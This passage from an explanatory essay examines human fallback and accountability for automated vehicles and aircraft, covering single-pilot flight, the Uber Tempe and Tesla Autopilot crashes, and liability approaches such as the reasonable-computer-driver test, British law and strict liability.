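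The study found that equivalent safety can't be demonstrated, which doesn't establish that solo flying is more dangerous. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of their planned systems, so the study could not assess how well those systems would make up for the missing pilot. A company seeking approval has good reason to supply such evidence, and until it does, a regulator has no grounds for assuming the evidence would be favourable.

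Pilots also have an interest in the outcome, because smaller crews could mean fewer jobs, and their unions have campaigned against the idea. Pilots answered the survey and rated their own fatigue in the simulator, so some may have exaggerated the problems. Exaggeration could not explain the choice of the wrong airport or the time people take to wake up. The researchers also doubted that airlines would save much unless regulators allowed longer working hours, which would add to fatigue.

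A companion study of flights with only one pilot on board, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), cites American records from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter flights and similar services had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Those flights often used small aircraft with simple autopilots. Some small aircraft can now land themselves in an emergency, so the difference might be smaller today.

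The standard for airliners would still be very hard to meet. Pilots aged 55 to 65 have about a one-in-a-million risk of sudden, complete incapacitation per flight hour. If every such case destroyed the aircraft, the risk would be 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, so an automatic system would have to save the aircraft in at least 999 of every 1,000 cases.

Partial incapacity is far more common. Pilots in the survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, though this probably includes severe tiredness. Most of these cases would not cause an accident, but an automatic monitor would have to decide when to intervene, and false alarms could repeatedly wake the resting pilot.

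### What a limit needs in order to work

Whether a person can serve as the fallback depends first on time:

| Situation | Time available | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An automated car asks its driver to take over | at least 10 seconds under the UN lane-keeping rule | regain control, which took drivers 2 to 26 seconds in one simulator study |
| Cabin pressure fails suddenly at 35,000 feet | 15 to 30 seconds before confusion sets in | wake up, if resting, and put on an oxygen mask |
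| An airliner stalls at cruising height, as Air France 447 did | about 4 minutes | recover, though a pilot who was asleep may be groggy for up to 35 minutes |

Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) reports how long drivers took to resume control from the car when the takeover was not urgent. A rule based on the average driver would give the slowest drivers too little time, so the car still needs to be able to stop by itself.

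If a person would have too little time to act, the limit has to work without human action. During the FAA's review of the 737 MAX, the agency and Boeing found another very rare computer fault that pilots would have had to correct quickly. Boeing added a monitor rather than relying on more training. The monitor compares the two flight computers and shuts off a false command to the stabiliser.

A safety monitor must be independent of the fault it guards against, and a different kind of sensor gives more independence than a second copy of the same one. With only two readings, software can tell that one is wrong but often not which, so it also needs something safe to do when they disagree. The redesigned MCAS can stay off when its sensors disagree because pilots rarely need it, but an automated car that has lost its view of the road cannot just switch itself off.

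EASA now plans to develop better cockpit monitoring for flights with two pilots at the controls. The agency will consider removing one of the pilots only after new systems have proven beneficial on those flights. If a monitor fails to detect that a pilot has fallen asleep, the other pilot can wake him and report the failure.

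## Who answers when an automated system causes harm

If a robotaxi runs over a pedestrian, her family may want to know what happened, receive money for their loss, see somebody punished and be sure it will not happen to anyone else. People call all of these accountability, but the family can get one without the others. For example, an investigator can explain the crash without compensating the family, and an insurer can pay them even if nobody changes the software.

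An average crash rate, such as Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, does not explain why a particular car hit a particular woman. Someone must also pay her hospital bill, though a low crash rate makes such bills easier to afford. Suppose each injury crash costs $100,000 (an invented figure). Injury crashes would then cost 38 cents a mile at the human rate in Waymo's cities and 7 cents a mile at Waymo's rate. The company could pay for every one of its injury crashes, including those that other drivers caused, and still spend less than a fifth of the human figure per mile.

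A good average safety record may justify a lighter punishment, but it doesn't settle guilt. Koopman and Widen point out that courts decide guilt on the facts of the case and consider a person's history only when they choose the penalty. A first-time drunk driver may qualify for a diversion programme that is closed to repeat offenders. Punishing a company whose cars save lives may lead to more deaths if the company withdraws them. That risk is a good reason to prefer a fine to a ban, but it doesn't justify ignoring careless driving.

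Even when an automated system's crash rate is falling, somebody needs the power and the duty to fix any fault that remains, because the overall rate can fall while one fault stays in place. A falling rate does suggest that somebody is fixing faults, so average safety performance comes closer to replacing accountability in preventing repeat accidents than in accountability's other roles.

### The responsibility gap

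Blame normally depends on control. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias illustrates this with a candle. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that an operating manual transfers control of a machine from its maker to its user by describing how the machine will behave.

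Nobody can write a manual that predicts everything a machine will do if it keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, then runs into a child and injures him. The parents did not tell the robot to gallop, and the manufacturer did not program it to. If nobody had enough control over the robot to deserve the blame, there is a responsibility gap. Matthias thought society would have to face this gap or give up learning machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

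The example is less convincing than it looks, because the manufacturer could have capped the robot's speed. It could not have predicted galloping, but Matthias himself says that a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, so the manufacturer knew that the robot would sometimes do something unexpected near children. A dog owner cannot predict which visitor his dog will bite either, but he can keep it on a lead. Driverless cars fit the argument even less well if engineers test and release each version of the software, because the company then chooses which software the cars run.

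Some harm will still happen despite sensible limits and careful testing. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through insurance and taxes. The responsibility gap he describes is therefore mostly a problem for people who want to punish someone, and much less for a victim who needs money. He has since emphasized power more than prediction, and the Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

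### The safety driver in Tempe

When an automated system causes harm, people often blame someone who had too little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technology while the nearest human operator takes the blame.

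On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

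Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed, but she was looking down. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, her phone was streaming a television talent show. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

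Elish's idea fits this case only in part. Tempe police calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 43 feet short of Herzberg, so Vasquez did have control over whether the car hit her. But Uber decided how much depended on Vasquez. Five months earlier it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked whether operators were watching the road. People monitor reliable machines badly, so an operator was likely to look away eventually. The criminal case punished Vasquez, although only Uber could make another such death less likely across its fleet.

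Htin would judge the company by a formula that American courts often use for negligence, named after the judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L.

Suppose a death counts as a loss of $10 million. A second operator costs $50,000 a year per car and lowers the yearly chance of a death by one in 1,000. That reduction is worth $10,000, less than she costs, so leaving her out would not be negligent. A camera that sounds an alarm when the operator looks away costs $1,000 a year and lowers the chance by one in 2,000. That reduction is worth $5,000, more than the camera costs, so leaving it out would be negligent. Htin wants courts to hold a company liable if it puts a person in charge of a machine without designing the job so that a person can do it. But somebody has to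 estimate how much a precaution lowers the chance of a death, and for a new machine there may be little to base the estimate on.

### The Autopilot verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to pay attention at all times. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

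The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it did not warn McGee about them or brake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for not paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla's manual said the car's steering feature was only for highways and similar roads, but the software let drivers use it on rural roads like this one.

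In August 2025 a jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, although Tesla wanted him to bear all the blame. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The result depended heavily on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who bears most of the fault collects nothing. In those states, McGee's family would probably have received no money from Tesla if he had been the one killed, even though the car's design would have been the same.

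Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the company by pointing to its average effect on safety. WYSU (2025) quotes him telling shareholders that what matters is whether Tesla is reducing the number of road deaths. In court, claims of this kind worked against the company. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn drivers of an obvious danger. Judge Beth Bloom answered that the danger of relying on Autopilot might not have been obvious, partly because Musk had called it safer than human drivers and Tesla had published statistics supporting that claim. Advertising a good average encourages people to trust the machine even in places where the average does not apply.

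Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and Tesla appealed. In July, business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The victims' lawyers had said the car should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. They also argue that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to lawsuits for lacking others.

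Their argument is strongest on braking, since a car that brakes for objects beside the road will also brake for no good reason and may get hit from behind. It is weaker on the other two, because General Motors was already selling a Cadillac whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching. That was unusual at the time, but it shows that a manufacturer could have done it.

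The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut them from $200 million to about $128 million. The victims' side defended the verdict in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*), and Tesla was still pressing its appeal in November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

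### The reasonable computer driver

The Tesla trial came more than six years after the crash and centered on whether the car was defective. Koopman and Widen (2023), in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety*, propose a simpler test, which would turn their ban on negligent driving into a rule about who pays. When an automated car causes a crash, a court would compare its driving with what an attentive, sober human driver would have done. The maker would be liable if the car did worse, however good the fleet's record, and would otherwise owe nothing for how the car drove.

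Widen and Koopman want legislators to create a legal category called the "computer driver". In the United States, states regulate drivers while the federal government regulates vehicle equipment. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they worry that without the new category, liability for driving could pass from the states to the federal government simply because software had replaced the driver.

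Control can also pass between the car and a person. Under Koopman's rule, the computer has the duty of care while it is steering. If it asks the person to take over, she has ten seconds before the duty passes to her, according to AutoVision News. This should prevent a company from handing over control just before a crash and blaming the driver. However, in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman (2023) expects a supervising driver to intervene when a reasonable person would know to. McGee's crash would still be hard to judge, because the computer was steering while he pressed the accelerator.

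Koopman and Widen's own example is clearer. A man turns on his car's automated driving and goes to sleep in a reclining seat that the maker provided for the purpose. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk. Her family could sue the maker under either approach:

| | Reasonable-driver test | Product liability in Florida |
|---|---|---|
| What the family has to prove | The computer was driving, ran a red light and killed her | The car had a defect, and the defect caused her death |
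| Main evidence | Video and the timing of the traffic lights | Software records and expert witnesses |
| The maker's best defence | A careful driver would have done the same, for example because the brakes failed | The design was reasonably safe |

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. The first is whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The family could argue that people who buy a car they can sleep in expect it to stop at red lights. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. An expert might say that the software relied on one camera, which was blinded by low sun, and that a second sensor would have detected the red light. Florida law does not hold a manufacturer liable for every accident involving its product, so the death alone would not establish liability.

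The family would probably win either way, but a product liability case would cost much more. If the experts cost $300,000, a lawyer might still take a death claim worth several million dollars, but would turn away a cyclist with a broken wrist and a $60,000 claim. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed a woman's claim that a faulty Tesla touchscreen had made her lose control, because she had no expert to support it. A European Union directive will ease this burden for products newly sold from 9 December 2026. If a product is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove that it was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the victim need only show that this was likely. The court must then presume it unless the maker proves otherwise.

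Product liability works better than the reasonable-driver test where a machine ought to outperform people. Suppose a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph). A careful person takes about 1.5 seconds to react, and by then the car has reached the child. A computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after about 17 metres. If a bug delays the computer by 1.2 seconds, the child gets hurt, but the maker passes the reasonable-driver test because the car has driven no worse than a careful person. Under product liability, an expert could still show that the bug was a defect. Cases like this one are a good reason to keep product liability alongside the new test, as Koopman would.

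### Laws that name somebody

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, a state law has let police send the company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no fine, but the company must report it to the DMV, which can restrict or suspend its permit. The law makes the company responsible for preventing a repeat, since it can change the software, and lets the state act on a violation that hurt nobody. It does little for victims, who must still claim compensation in the usual way.

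Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a car goes on the road. Each approved model must have a company that answers for how it drives and has the money to meet its obligations. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, but she must take over if the car issues a proper request. Regulators can fine the company, order it to put things right or withdraw its approval. People who hide safety information from regulators can go to prison.

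The law also provides for inspectors who explain crashes without assigning blame. Under a separate 2018 act, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to prove a defect to be paid.

The full framework is not yet in force, so these protections remain untested. They also would not have covered Vasquez or McGee, because she was supervising a test car and he was using driver assistance. Britain has largely settled who answers when a car drives itself, but a supervising driver can still become a moral crumple zone. The act also bans marketing that could lead people to think a car can drive itself when it cannot, which might have helped in McGee's case.

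### Paying without blame

Supporters of automation can reply that victims mostly need money, and that the law could provide it without limiting the machine. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was not careless. It buys insurance, which costs more if the product is dangerous. If a $1 million software fix would save $3 million in claims, the company has a good reason to make it without a regulator's order. Htin objects that strict liability for unforeseeable harms would act as a tax on innovation. That concern is serious for a car that is 10% safer than human drivers, but less so for one as safe as Waymo's, because the company would have little to pay in injury claims.

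Strict liability works like the price on harm in Weitzman's theory, so it suits frequent, moderate damage, such as ordinary car crashes. It does not deal with violations that have not hurt anyone yet, such as Waymo's school bus cases, because there is no injury for an insurer to pay for. It also fails when nobody can trace the harm. If a patient dies because a stalled robotaxi delayed her ambulance, her family may never find out what caused the delay. If they do, they must still show that she would have lived had the ambulance come on time. A settlement can also leave a crash unexplained if the company pays on condition that the details stay secret.

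The most serious problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. The invented machine has a 1% yearly chance of killing 5,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the event would cost $50 billion, or an average of $500 million a year. But the owners of a company worth $5 billion can lose only that much, so their average loss is $50 million a year. They would turn down a safeguard that removed the danger for $100 million a year, even though it would prevent an average of $500 million a year in harm to others. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers were willing to cover the whole $50 billion.

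Nuclear power has faced the same problem for decades, because an accident can cost more than the plant's owner can pay. American law requires reactor owners to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide about $16 billion. If that ran out, Congress would have to decide what to do. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, and it took control of the plant's owner to keep the company from collapsing.
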